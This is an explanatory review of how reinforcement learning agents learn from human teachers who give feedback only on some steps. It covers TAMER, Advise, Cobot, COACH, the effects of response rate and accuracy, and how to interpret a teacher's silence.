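# Learning from human feedback that does not come at every step

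## What is optional feedback, and why do teachers skip steps?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions lead to good results. In interactive reinforcement learning, a person, the teacher, watches the agent learn and either judges what it has just done or suggests what it should do next. Few teachers respond to every action. An agent may act several times a second, or every few minutes for months, and its teacher may look away, hesitate, lose interest or see nothing worth correcting. Feedback is optional when the agent continues whether or not the teacher responds. The designer has to decide how the agent treats steps that got no response, and that decision affects what the agent learns.

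### A training session

Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, asked twenty university students to each teach an agent to drive a simulated car out of a valley. The car's engine is too weak to climb the slope directly, so the car has to roll back and forth to build up speed. On each step the agent observes the state, which is the car's position and velocity, and takes one of three actions: accelerate left, accelerate right, or coast. The environment then returns a reward, a number that scores the step. In this task, known as Mountain Car, the reward is −1 for every step until the car reaches the top, so a faster escape earns a higher total reward.

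On each step, the student had half a second to press a key. Ten students could approve or disapprove of the agent's last action, and the other ten could recommend "left" or "right" for its next one. Any student could also do nothing, and the agent then continued as an ordinary reinforcement learner. Students ended the session when they thought the car had learned or when they got tired of teaching.

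Evaluative feedback judges an action the agent has already taken, while advice recommends which action to take next. Advice can carry more information. If an agent has eight possible actions, recommending one of them conveys three bits, while approval or disapproval conveys one. To evaluate, a teacher must notice what the agent did, whereas to advise, the teacher must know which action is right in the current state.

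The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy. In this experiment the policy came from Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the agent's estimate of the total future reward from taking that action there, with each later reward r counting for a little less:

Q(s, a) ≈ expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here s is the state, a the action, and γ the discount factor, which Bignold and colleagues set to 0.9. After every step the agent corrects its estimate a little:

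Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The new symbols are s′ (the next state), a′ (the actions available there) and α (the learning rate, which was 0.25). The agent usually took the action with the highest Q-value, but on each step it had a 5% chance of choosing at random. These random choices, called exploration, let the agent find out whether an action it rarely takes is better than the one it currently rates highest. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) describe balancing exploration with the use of existing knowledge as an important challenge in the field in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*.

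### Two ways to use a judgement

Bignold and colleagues turned each approval into +1 and each disapproval into −1, and added the number to the task's own reward. This is a form of reward shaping, which *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020) expresses as R′ = R + F, where R is the task's reward and F is the teacher's addition. Every step in Mountain Car has a reward of −1, so a step the student approved came to 0, a disapproved step came to −2, and a step without a key press stayed at −1. If a student approves a good move ten times and then stops giving feedback, the reward for that move drops from 0 to −1, although the student's opinion of it hasn't changed.

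In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) used a different method, TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), which ignores the task's reward. They reason that a person who judges an action already has its long-term effects in mind, so the judgement is a direct label on the action and the agent doesn't need to add up future rewards. The agent therefore learns a model of the teacher's judgements, Ĥ(s, a), and takes the action with the highest predicted judgement.

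In each round of the basic algorithm, the program reads the feedback h that has come in since the previous step. If h is not zero, the program computes the error, h − Ĥ(s, a), and adjusts the model to reduce it. It then observes the new state, predicts the teacher's rating for every available action, and takes the action with the highest prediction. The teacher drives exploration, because repeated disapproval lowers an action's predicted rating below that of some alternative, which the program then tries. Knox and Stone acknowledge that this fails when the teacher does not know of an action or cannot tell what it is worth.

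### No response and a response of zero

The condition "if h is not zero" means that the model is not updated on steps the teacher skips. Knox and Stone's reason is that the teacher may not be paying attention, or may have stopped training because the policy is already satisfactory.

Without the condition, an agent can abandon an action that nobody has criticised. As an invented example, suppose the model predicts a rating of 0.8 for action A, which the teacher has often approved, and 0.3 for action B in the same state, and that each update moves a prediction one tenth of the way towards the feedback. The teacher is now content and stops pressing keys. If the program treats every empty step as a rating of zero, the prediction for A falls to 0.72 after one step, 0.65 after two and 0.28 after ten, so the agent switches to B. With the condition, the prediction for A stays at 0.8 for as long as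 the teacher gives no feedback.

A rating of zero, which judges an action to be neither good nor bad, is different from a missing response, which is a gap in the data. TAMER keeps the two separate, with the drawback that a teacher cannot register indifference. *Human / AI Interaction Loop Training* (Navidi, 2020) merges them, using one neutral value both when a teacher is unavailable and when a teacher prefers not to give an opinion. Its update rule moves the predicted feedback towards the feedback received, so if the neutral value is treated as zero, long absences gradually erase earlier approval, as in the example above.

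Ignoring steps without feedback can also lose information. Some teachers mostly punish mistakes and don't respond to good moves, so their silence weakly suggests that a move was good. A learning algorithm that modeled the teacher's habits could use this information, but TAMER discards it.

### Four kinds of missing response

A teacher may give no feedback on a step for any of four reasons. One is that the teacher didn't see the step, because they were distracted or the agent moved too fast to follow. In that case, the missing feedback carries no information about the action.

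The teacher may also have seen the step and chosen not to respond, perhaps because they were satisfied, unsure of the right answer, or tired. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, account for this in their formal description of the feedback process by giving the teacher a state, just as the agent has one. The teacher's state can include what they know and how exhausted they are.

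A response may also come late. The step the teacher meant to judge then appears to have received no feedback, and a later step receives feedback meant for an earlier one. From experience and studies of human reaction times, Knox and Stone conclude that teachers have enough time to respond to a particular action when steps are several seconds apart, but not when there are several steps per second. They extended TAMER to spread late feedback over recent actions.

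Finally, the teacher may have left. "Silence" strictly means a step on which the teacher could have responded but did not, so steps after the teacher leaves do not count. An agent cannot distinguish the two cases from a log of key presses alone, but it can if it also has some record of who is present.

Two probabilities roughly describe a part-time teacher. The response rate, L, is the probability that the teacher responds on a given step. The consistency, C, is the probability that a response is correct. Over 100 steps, a teacher with L = 0.5 and C = 0.9 gives on average 45 correct responses and 5 wrong ones, and skips the other 50 steps. This description is convenient for simulations, but a fixed L assumes that the chance of a skipped step doesn't depend on how well the agent is doing or how long the session has lasted, as it does with real teachers.

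### How feedback falls off

*Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, reports a five-month field trial in 2000 of a software agent in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where users meet and talk in virtual rooms. Every few minutes the agent, also called Cobot, chose one of nine actions, such as raising a topic, introducing two users, starting a word game or staying quiet. Anyone could type a command to reward or punish it, and common verbs such as "hug" and "spank" counted as weaker feedback. The program kept a separate model of each user's preferences and combined the models of those present, so a user's departure did not count as feedback.

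Cobot took 63,123 actions, and users rewarded or punished 3,171 of them, about one in twenty. Of the 254 users who gave any feedback, 218 gave it 20 times or fewer, while one, "User M", gave it 594 times, almost a fifth of the total.

Cobot learned what User M wanted. Its model for M chose a word game called a roll call with probability 0.99, in line with M's rewards. Yet the average reward per action fell over the five months, both for M and for the whole community. The total amount of feedback, counting rewards and punishments alike, also fell. Isbell and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that users' tastes change, so a habit that once amused them starts to irritate them. The other is that satisfied users see no need to keep rewarding an agent that already behaves as they wish. In support of the second, they point to User M and another dedicated trainer, User S, who both responded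 less often even as Cobot came to match their preferences.

With only two users and no comparison group, the trial cannot show whether people stopped giving feedback because they were bored or because they were content, since both would lead to the same silence. It does show that feedback can decline while learning succeeds, which makes average reward a misleading measure of success. If users stopped because they were content, their ratings were what statisticians call missing not at random, meaning that whether a user gave a rating depended on what the rating would have been.

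Trainers also give less feedback later in a training session. In *Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2016) had 561 visitors to an Amsterdam science museum train TAMER agents to play Infinite Mario, a video game in the style of Super Mario. Li, Hung and Whiteson count 209 adults and 352 children among the visitors. In all four versions of the experiment, the number of steps with feedback rose at first and then dropped steeply. Because trainers often give a lot of feedback early and very little later, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, in *Facial feedback for reinforcement learning*, looked to trainers' facial expressions as a further source of evaluations.

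### What changes a teacher's response rate

One possible reason for the decline is that teachers know the agent is learning and ease off once it performs tolerably. *How humans teach agents* (Knox, Glass and colleagues, 2012) tested this with 57 people who trained TAMER agents to play Tetris; 27 knew they were teaching, while 30 believed they were criticising a recording. If teachers ease off on purpose, those who thought they were critics should have kept responding for longer, but they did not. The Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses account for the data, was 4.67 to 1 in favour of no difference in response frequency, and the two groups' agents performed about equally well.

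The wording of the instructions may matter more. In that experiment, participants were told to press a key if the agent had made a good or bad move, and they responded often. In their next experiment, Knox and colleagues asked participants to press a key only if they felt it necessary to reward or punish the agent, and a nearly identical group responded less often. Other differences between the two experiments could have contributed. Still, a designer who wants to interpret silence should know what the teacher thought a key press was for.

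The next experiment tested whether bad play brings a teacher's attention back, using 79 participants in three groups. For 19 of them, the agent always made the move with the highest predicted rating. For another 30, the agent tended to pick worse moves when its teacher's recent response rate fell. This rate depended so heavily on the latest steps that one skipped step after an unbroken run of responses cut it from 1 to 0.2. For the remaining 30, the agent also misplayed, but on a schedule copied from someone else's session, which separated the effect of bad play itself from the effect of bad play in response to neglect.

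In the full sample, the groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave feedback. When Knox and colleagues looked only at people who had trained their agents well, teachers whose agents reacted to neglect gave feedback more often than teachers whose agents always played their best. This comparison involved only 10 people and 16 people, and at p < 0.1 the difference misses the usual standard of significance, so it is weak support for the idea that an agent's errors will bring back a teacher who has stopped giving feedback. The misplaying agents also learned less well in the full sample (p = 0.015 and p = 0.024 for the two groups). Knox and colleagues suggest that feedback on poor moves does little to separate the best move from the second best, or that frustrated teachers judged less carefully.

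Showing teachers how the agent was doing had a clearer effect on how much feedback they gave. Li, Whiteson and colleagues (2015), in *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, let 51 people train Tetris agents over the internet, as often as they liked for a week. Sixteen saw only the game. Another 16 also saw a bar graph of the lines the agent cleared in each game, and 19 saw a graph of the agent's uncertainty, which the program calculated from how far the current state was from states that had already received feedback. People who saw the bar graph gave 1.7 times more feedback than those who saw only the game, and people who saw the uncertainty graph gave 3.9 times more.

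The extra feedback was not equally useful. Final agents cleared an average of 1,242 lines per game when their trainers saw the performance graph, 927 when they saw the plain game and 645 when they saw the uncertainty graph, although neither graph's result differed significantly from the plain game's. Li and colleagues suspect that people who watched the uncertainty graph pressed keys to lower the bars instead of judging the play. The performance group trained for 5.7 times more steps than the control group but gave only 1.7 times more feedback, so its members pressed a key less than half as often per step and left most steps without feedback.

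Competition also encourages trainers to give feedback. In the museum experiment, visitors who learned how their agent compared with other trainers' agents gave more feedback during the first 1,000 steps. Their agents also learned better (p = 0.035), with the largest benefit for the best trainers. Their feedback still declined later. *Social interaction for efficient agent learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2018), a study with 85 participants, found that a leaderboard raised both trainers' engagement and agents' performance, and that sending trainers messages about their agent's rank raised both further.

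### Evaluators and advisers

Among the students who taught the Mountain Car agent, advisers responded on more than twice as many steps as evaluators. The share of steps that drew a response, which estimates L and accounts for differences in session length, was almost twice as high among advisers. With ten people in each group, that difference is uncertain (p = 0.11). Bignold and colleagues call it significant only because they set their threshold at 0.1146, which matches one of their own results.

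There is much stronger evidence for a difference in accuracy, which is an estimate of C. Advice was correct about twice as often as evaluation (t = 14.6). Bignold and colleagues attribute much of the gap to late feedback. In Mountain Car the right direction seldom changes from one step to the next, so a recommendation of "left" that arrives one step late is usually still right. But an untrained agent switches actions almost at random, so a late "wrong" may be applied to a correct action. C therefore depends partly on the task and the keyboard, and a teacher with perfect judgement can still have a low C.

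Evaluators also gave mostly positive judgements, 66% on average and at least 57% for every participant. Bignold and colleagues take this to confirm that people respond more readily to actions they consider correct. The share of praise alone cannot show that, because it would also be high if the agent had mostly acted correctly.

Their map of where the students responded shows higher response rates at the edges of the valley, in states that the car reaches once it has learned to drive well. These also tended to be the last states in which participants responded before they ended the session. The students kept responding while the car improved and then left, whereas User M and User S gave Cobot less and less feedback as it improved. Satisfied teachers may gradually give less feedback when an agent is always around, but stop all at once when they are free to close the program.

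## How much does learning suffer when responses are rare?

A teacher who seldom responds can slow an agent's learning, make its performance unstable during training, or leave it with a worse policy at the end. These problems can occur separately. An agent that needs ten times as many steps may still reach a perfect policy, and an agent that improves quickly may later get worse. Most experiments measure only one of these problems, usually slow learning. Nearly all use simulated teachers, because a researcher can set a simulated teacher's response rate L and consistency C exactly.

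### What one label is worth

*Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) works out how much an agent should believe a teacher who responds only sometimes and is only sometimes correct. In its algorithm, Advise, the teacher can label an action "right" or "wrong" after the agent takes it. Advise treats the label as evidence about which action is best in that state, not as a reward. The survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the recognition that human feedback is not a reward as the central theoretical contribution of research on human shaping.

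Suppose an action has received r "right" labels and w "wrong" labels, and that it was as likely to be good as bad before any labels came in. If the action is good, these labels had probability C^r (1 − C)^w. If it is bad, they had probability (1 − C)^r C^w. Bayes' rule then gives

P(good) = C^r (1 − C)^w / [ C^r (1 − C)^w + (1 − C)^r C^w ]

Dividing the top and bottom by C^w (1 − C)^w leaves only the difference between the two counts, D = r − w:

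P(good) = C^D / [ C^D + (1 − C)^D ]

With C = 0.8, each extra "right" label multiplies the odds that the action is good by 0.8/0.2, or 4. At D = 1 the odds are 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80. The probability rises to 0.94 at D = 2 and 0.98 at D = 3.

L does not appear in the formula because a skipped step has probability 1 − L whether the action was good or bad, and this factor cancels. This holds only if the teacher skips good and bad actions equally often, but a teacher who mainly punishes mistakes skips good actions more often.

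Griffith and colleagues also assume that each state has one best action, so a "right" label for one action counts against the others. Each action's weight is C^D × (1 − C)^S, where S is the sum of the other actions' D values. The agent multiplies each weight by the probability its own policy gives that action, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Its own policy comes from Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a probability distribution for each Q-value instead of a single number, so it can estimate how likely each action is to be the best.

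Suppose that, from its own experience, the agent would choose action A 70% of the time and action B 30% of the time, and the teacher has labelled B "right" twice and never labelled A. With C = 0.8, the weights are 0.04 for A and 0.64 for B. The products are 0.028 and 0.192, so after rescaling the agent chooses B 87% of the time. If the teacher had given no labels, both weights would be 1 and the split would stay at 70 to 30, so the Advise agent would behave like an ordinary reinforcement learner.

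### Rare labels and wrong labels

Each time the agent tries a good action, D rises by 1 with probability LC and falls by 1 with probability L(1 − C). After n tries, D averages nL(2C − 1). Random fluctuations in D grow only with the square root of n, so the trend eventually outweighs them unless C is 0.5, in which case the labels carry no information. If C is above 0.5, D tends to rise for good actions and fall for bad ones, and P(good) approaches 1 or 0 respectively. If C is below 0.5, these trends reverse, but the formula corrects for this, since an agent that knows its teacher is usually wrong can do the opposite of what the labels suggest.

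Griffith and colleagues conclude that the agent will eventually learn the optimal policy with any L above 0 and any C other than 0.5. To do so, it must keep trying every action and know C, or at least whether C is above or below 0.5.

L also has to be above 0 in every state, not just on average. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that cannot always see their rewards, for instance because no human supervisor works in the evening. An agent can learn an optimal policy if continued exploration keeps revealing every reward, but no algorithm can guarantee this if even one reward is never visible. An Advise agent is less affected by this problem than an agent whose only reward comes from a supervisor, because it can still learn from the task's own reward in states the teacher never sees.

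The formula also shows how long learning takes. At C = 0.8, each label raises a good action's D by 0.6 on average, so reaching D = 3 takes about 5 labels. Getting 5 labels takes about 10 tries at L = 0.5 and about 50 at L = 0.1, so with a fifth of the response rate, the agent needs five times as many tries to reach the same confidence.

A drop in consistency slows learning far more. At C = 0.55, each extra "right" label multiplies the odds by only 1.22, so matching the 64-to-1 odds of the earlier example takes D = 21. Each label raises D by only 0.1 on average, so the agent needs about 210 labels. With a teacher who has C = 0.55 and labels every action, the agent therefore takes about four times as long to reach these odds as with a teacher who has C = 0.8 and labels one action in ten.

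Human teachers can respond much less often and less accurately than simulations assume. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives figures from a human trial in Mountain Car, in which evaluators responded on about 27% of steps and were correct 48.5% of the time. By the formula, an agent that knew these rates would need about 2,200 labels, or more than 8,000 tries of the same action, to reach odds of 64 to 1. If late key presses explain much of the inaccuracy, as Bignold and colleagues believed, matching each response to the action it was meant for would help such an agent much more than doubling how often its teacher responds.

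### Advise against three other methods

Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with three methods that convert labels into numbers. One is reward shaping, as in the Mountain Car experiment. Action biasing leaves the task's reward unchanged and adds the number to the Q-value when the agent chooses an action. In control sharing, the agent sometimes chooses its action based on the teacher's past feedback alone. All three use an influence weight that rises with each response and decays between responses.

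The agents played small versions of two video games. Pac-Man had a 5 × 5 grid with two food pellets and a ghost, and Frogger had a 4 × 4 grid with two cars and two water hazards. An agent gained 500 points for winning, lost 500 for losing, and lost 1 for every time step. The simulated teacher knew the best action in each state. The scores below cover the first 300 episodes (complete games). Zero means the agent did as well as one with no teacher, and a negative score means it did worse.

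| Teacher | Game | Advise | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always responds, always correct (L = 1, C = 1) | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Rare but correct (L = 0.1, C = 1) | Pac-Man | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Moderate (L = 0.5, C = 0.8) | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 |
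| | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Frequent but inconsistent (L = 1, C = 0.55) | Pac-Man | −0.01 | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 |
| | Frogger | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0.00 |

In Griffith and colleagues' table, the L and C values for the rare teacher and the inconsistent teacher are swapped. Their text and learning curves show that the heavy losses came from the inconsistent teacher.

With a tenth of the labels, Advise kept 27% of its gain in Pac-Man and 36% in Frogger. No method did worse with a rare but correct teacher than with no teacher. With the frequent but inconsistent teacher, action biasing and reward shaping did worse than with no teacher in Pac-Man, and control sharing did worse in both games. Control sharing also scored below zero with the moderate teacher in Pac-Man, but by less than one standard deviation. Advise's score of −0.01 is indistinguishable from zero.

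The influence weights help explain this pattern. They rise with every response, correct or not, so a teacher who responds constantly gains a lot of influence even when nearly half the labels are wrong. A teacher who seldom responds gains little influence, so they can do little damage.

The comparison favours Advise in one respect, because Griffith and colleagues gave it the true value of C in each case but tuned the other methods only for the perfect teacher. In a further test with L = 0.5 and C = 0.8, they gave Advise wrong estimates of C. With an estimate of 0.55, the agent learned much as if it had no teacher. An estimate of 1.0 sped up learning in both games, but they warn that overestimating C can lead to a worse final policy, especially when feedback is very infrequent. An agent that assumes C = 1 treats a single label as proof, and if labels are rare, it may wait a long time for one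 that corrects a mistake.

Rare feedback caused a different problem with reward shaping, where the agent could get stuck in an endless loop. In Frogger this happened whenever a label was worth more than 1 point, so Griffith and colleagues had to keep each label's value at 1. One likely cause is that an agent can earn praise for a step, move back through a state the teacher has never labelled, and earn the praise again.

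In a larger game, each state gets fewer labels from the same teacher. One test used a 6 × 6 Frogger with four cars and 33,360 labelled states, with L = 0.5 and C = 0.8. Advise still learned faster than an agent with no teacher over 50,000 episodes. The other three methods had almost no effect, because their influence weights were set for the small game and decayed too fast for a game that takes much longer to learn.

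In *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested even rarer responses in Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. They used the same three alternatives to Advise, plus a method that adds the teacher's numbers to the Q-values. With L = 1 and C = 0.5, all four methods did badly, and control sharing never settled on a working policy. With L = 0.01 and C = 0.8, all four beat an agent with no teacher, but in Pac-Man, responses on 1% of steps made little difference to any method. Like the Griffith scores, these results mainly measure how fast the agent learned.

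### When more responses do harm

Wrong responses do more harm when they are given as advice, because the agent acts on them immediately. In *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019) simulated a robot that had to wipe a table with a sponge while moving a cup out of the way. A mistake such as reaching for one object while holding another ended the attempt with a reward of −1. A second agent, already trained, advised the robot on its next action. Cruz and colleagues tested every combination of L and C at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, with 100 learners per combination.

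Raising L, the chance of advice at each step, made little difference to the reward the robots collected, while raising C, the chance that the advice was right, made a large one. At C = 0.75, more advice slightly lowered the reward because it exposed the robots to more errors. If a quarter of all advice is wrong, a robot has a 28% chance of getting through 20 steps without any wrong advice at L = 0.25, but only a 0.3% chance at L = 1. With L held at 0.25, a teacher with C = 0.8 was about as useful as no teacher, and a teacher with C = 0.95 was almost as good as a perfect one. These scores count reward collected while the teacher was still advising, so they reflect both what the robot had learned and the errors the teacher was causing at the time.

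*Quantifying the Effect of Feedback Frequency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Harnack, Pivin-Bachler and Navarro-Guerrero, 2022) avoided this by testing every agent without its teacher. The agents learned to move a simulated robot arm to a target, using two or four arm joints of NAO, a small humanoid robot, or two, four or seven joints of a KUKA industrial arm. An agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the target and 0 otherwise. When the teacher responded to a move that took the arm further from the target, the agent undid the move and tried another. Harnack and colleagues compared eleven response rates from 0 to 0.99, with 20 agents at each rate.

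The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each group's failure rate and that of agents with no teacher, so negative numbers are improvements. "Early" compares the rates at the moment when the fastest group's failure rate first fell to 50%, or to 10% for the two-joint NAO. "Best" compares the lowest failure rates reached during training. A dash means no significant difference.

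| Task | Early, L = 0.2 | Early, L = 0.5 | Early, L = 0.99 | Best, L = 0.2 | Best, L = 0.5 | Best, L = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAO, 2 joints | −18.5 | −21.4 | −19.9 | – | −4.0 | −4.2 |
| NAO, 4 joints | – | −33.8 | −49.8 | – | – | +3.2 |
| KUKA, 2 joints | – | – | +11.2 | −4.9 | −4.3 | −3.7 |
| KUKA, 4 joints | −19.7 | −25.8 | +22.7 | – | – | +2.1 |
| KUKA, 7 joints | −32.0 | −28.2 | +21.4 | −4.4 | −6.9 | −1.8 |

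A teacher who responded on one step in five never did significant harm at either point, and gave a large early advantage in three of the five tasks. In the seven-joint task, that advantage was slightly larger than with a teacher who responded on half the steps. A teacher who responded on almost every step slowed early learning in all three KUKA tasks. In the four-joint NAO task, early learning was fastest with such a teacher, but the best result was worse than with no teacher.

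Harnack and colleagues suggest that a teacher who undoes nearly every bad move makes the training task too easy. The agent rarely finds itself in a bad position, so it doesn't learn to recover from one, and the teacher isn't there to help during the test. The early response rates that helped most lowered an untrained agent's failure rate only modestly, to between about 78% and 95% of its rate without help.

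Harnack and colleagues also observed instability. In the two-joint NAO task, agents with low response rates began to get worse after about 10,000 steps, while agents with high rates kept improving. The other two-joint task showed the same pattern, and in the seven-joint task the agents with low rates got worse for a time and then recovered. In the four-joint NAO task, however, the most heavily taught agents slowly got worse. Frequent feedback may steady learning, but the agents' learning settings may also explain the instability. They were tuned without a teacher and over a short training period, and the decline always began after that period had ended.

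### When and where the responses fall

If the best response rate changes during training, a teacher with limited time should choose when to respond. Yu and colleagues compared giving most of the input early, giving it at regular intervals, and giving it late. Ten volunteers taught agents to play the small Pac-Man game and Cart-Pole, five times each. A Pac-Man run lasted 30,000 episodes and took an hour or more, and by default the volunteers responded on about 1% of steps. In Pac-Man, agents learned much faster with early input than with regular or late input. Yu and colleagues show the learning curves but don't give figures for the size of the difference.

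The experiment's design gave early input an advantage. The teacher's influence started at 1 and fell by 1/30,000 after each episode, so responses in the last tenth of a run had at most a tenth of the initial influence. Late input also cannot improve the episodes that came before it, so it will look worse on a learning curve. The experiment shows that early input speeds learning, but it can't show whether late input would have produced an equally good final policy.

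Some newer methods also collect more feedback early on. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) describes one that asks for ratings often at the start of training and less often later. But in the two-joint KUKA task, Harnack and colleagues got better results from the reverse. They trained agents without a teacher at first, then raised L to 0.5 at epoch 14 and to 0.99 at epoch 18, where an epoch is one pass through the training targets. These agents learned as fast early on as agents with no teacher, and later kept improving like agents with a constant one, although each increase in L briefly made them worse. Harnack and colleagues chose this schedule after seeing how the fixed rates performed, and tried it on only one task. Yu's and Harnack's results may differ because Yu's teachers pointed the agent to good actions, while Harnack's teacher kept it from experiencing the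 consequences of bad ones.

How fast an agent learns also depends on which moves receive feedback. In *Policy Shaping in Domains with Multiple Optimal Policies*, Sahni, Harrison and colleagues (2016) used a grid with two equally short routes to a goal, one of them beside dangerous pits. Some simulated teachers praised good moves on both routes, while others praised moves on only one and gave no feedback anywhere else. Agents learned fastest from teachers who praised only the safe route. Even with a teacher who praised only the risky route, agents reached near-optimal reward by episode 109, compared with episode 177 for a teacher who praised both.

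A teacher can therefore respond in fewer places and still teach faster, if this keeps the agent from dividing its effort between two solutions. The benefit depends on the layout. In a larger grid with wide corridors and no pits, agents learned most slowly from the teacher who praised only one path, probably because there were many other good paths where they received no feedback.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

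Recent studies of interactive teaching often hold the response rate constant. For example, *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* (Liang and Cruz, 2026) used simulated advisers who responded on half of all steps and were correct 90% or 100% of the time. The newest tests that vary the amount of feedback come from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from recorded behaviour instead of acting for itself. The researchers reveal the rewards for some of the recorded states and hide the rest. These tests measure the quality of the final policy but not learning speed or stability during training.

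Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Which Rewards Matter?*, revealed the rewards for between 10% and 90% of states and replaced each missing reward with zero or the lowest possible reward. One of their tasks was a grid of two rooms joined by a narrow passage, in which the best possible score was 1. When the researchers chose the states at random, agents scored 0.3 with rewards revealed for 10% of states, 0.7 with 50% and 1.0 with 90%.

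When labelling instead favoured the states that appeared most often in the recordings, the scores were 0.0, 0.2 and 0.9. The passage between the rooms is essential to the task but appears rarely in the recordings. Favouring common states is closer to how a part-time teacher works, because someone who responds to a fixed share of steps mostly labels common situations. In other tasks, it worked better than choosing states at random. In one with a cliff to avoid, the average score at 30% coverage was −463 with common states labelled and −1,275 with random ones.

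Estimating missing rewards greatly reduces how many labels an agent needs. Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, trained a model on the known rewards, used it to estimate the missing ones cautiously, and then trained the agent on the known and estimated rewards. With randomly chosen labels, agents reached 95% of the score achieved with full feedback when 2.3% of states had labels in a medium-sized maze, 2.9% in a large maze and 7.1% in a task where a simulated two-legged animal learns to run. Choosing which states to label reduced these figures to between 0.15% and 0.71%.

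Labelling even these percentages of the steps is a lot of work for a person. The recordings hold 2 million, 4 million and 200,000 steps, so random labelling required roughly 45,000, 115,000 and 14,000 labels, far more than Cobot's users gave in five months. Simple rewards need far fewer labels. In an artificial task whose rewards depended on eight known features, 132 random labels out of a possible 4,096 were enough to reach 95%.

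The tasks in the two studies are too different to compare their percentages directly, but the contrast fits the argument for not treating a missing response as a response of zero. A model can also use one label to predict the rewards of many similar states. Both studies used exact rewards, and neither let the chance of a missing label depend on how good the action was, so results with human teachers could be considerably worse.

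A designer can raise the response rate by prompting the teacher, but this may lower the quality of the responses. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) had people rate a robot's movements around them in virtual reality. One group responded whenever they chose, and another responded when prompted. Voluntary feedback was closer than prompted feedback to people's later reports of how safe they had felt. The experiment did not test whether a robot would learn better from the voluntary responses.

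## What should a learner conclude from silence?

When a teacher watches an agent act and presses no key, the learning program can skip the step, record a response of zero, or try to infer something from the silence. Inference can provide information that the other two treatments miss, but if the program guesses wrong about the teacher's habits, it will draw the wrong conclusions.

Loftin, Peng and colleagues point out in *Learning Something from Nothing* that if praise counts as +1 and punishment as −1, recording silence as a zero makes it better than punishment and worse than praise, so the zero isn't neutral. A program that maximises reward cannot determine from a zero whether to keep the action, which avoided a −1, or try another, which might earn a +1.

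### How zeros wear down a good action

In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) built two simple learners that differ only in how they handle silence. Both keep the average feedback for each action in each situation and take the action with the highest average. An untried action has an average of zero. One learner, M−0, leaves silent steps out of the average, as TAMER does. The other, M+0, counts them as zeros, as Cobot does according to Loftin and colleagues.

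M+0 can abandon a correct action once a satisfied teacher stops responding, as can a TAMER agent that treats every silent step as a zero. If the correct action earns four praises, its average is 1, but nine silent steps then lower it to 0.31. A mediocre action that earned two praises and one punishment early in training has an average of 0.33, so the agent switches to it. Under M−0, the correct action's average stays at 1.

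Counting silence as zero can't turn a positive average negative, so an action that has earned more praise than punishment always stays ahead of an untried one. It does harm only when another action also has a positive average and enough silent steps have passed. A short training session may end before then.

Praise that is weaker than the learner predicts can do the same damage as a zero. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, showed this with TAMER on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. They wanted the robot to stay still whenever it saw a pink ball, and to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. They first rewarded it many times in quick succession for staying near the ball, which the program added up to one large reward, and then trained it to approach the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly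 stayed still. They gave it a single reward for this, and it drove forward, because one reward was much less than the total the program had learned to predict, and the predicted value of staying fell below that of moving.

### Feedback as a comparison with usual behaviour

MacGlashan and colleagues avoid this problem with COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), an algorithm based on a different idea of what a response measures. They argue that teachers judge an action by comparing it with what the agent usually does. The mathematical name for this comparison is the advantage:

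A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the average of the Q-values in state s, weighted by how often the agent takes each action. Suppose a good action is worth 10 and a bad one 0. If the agent takes the good action 20% of the time, V is 2 and the good action's advantage is 8. At 90%, its advantage is 1. Once the agent always takes the good action, its advantage is zero, so a teacher who gives feedback based on advantage stops praising it.

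The same action can also receive praise early in training and punishment later. If a third action is worth 6, its advantage is about +6 while the agent nearly always takes the bad action, and about −4 once the agent nearly always takes the good one.

COACH does not calculate advantages. It treats the teacher's response f as an estimate of the advantage and changes the policy directly:

θ ← θ + α f ∇ log π(s, a)

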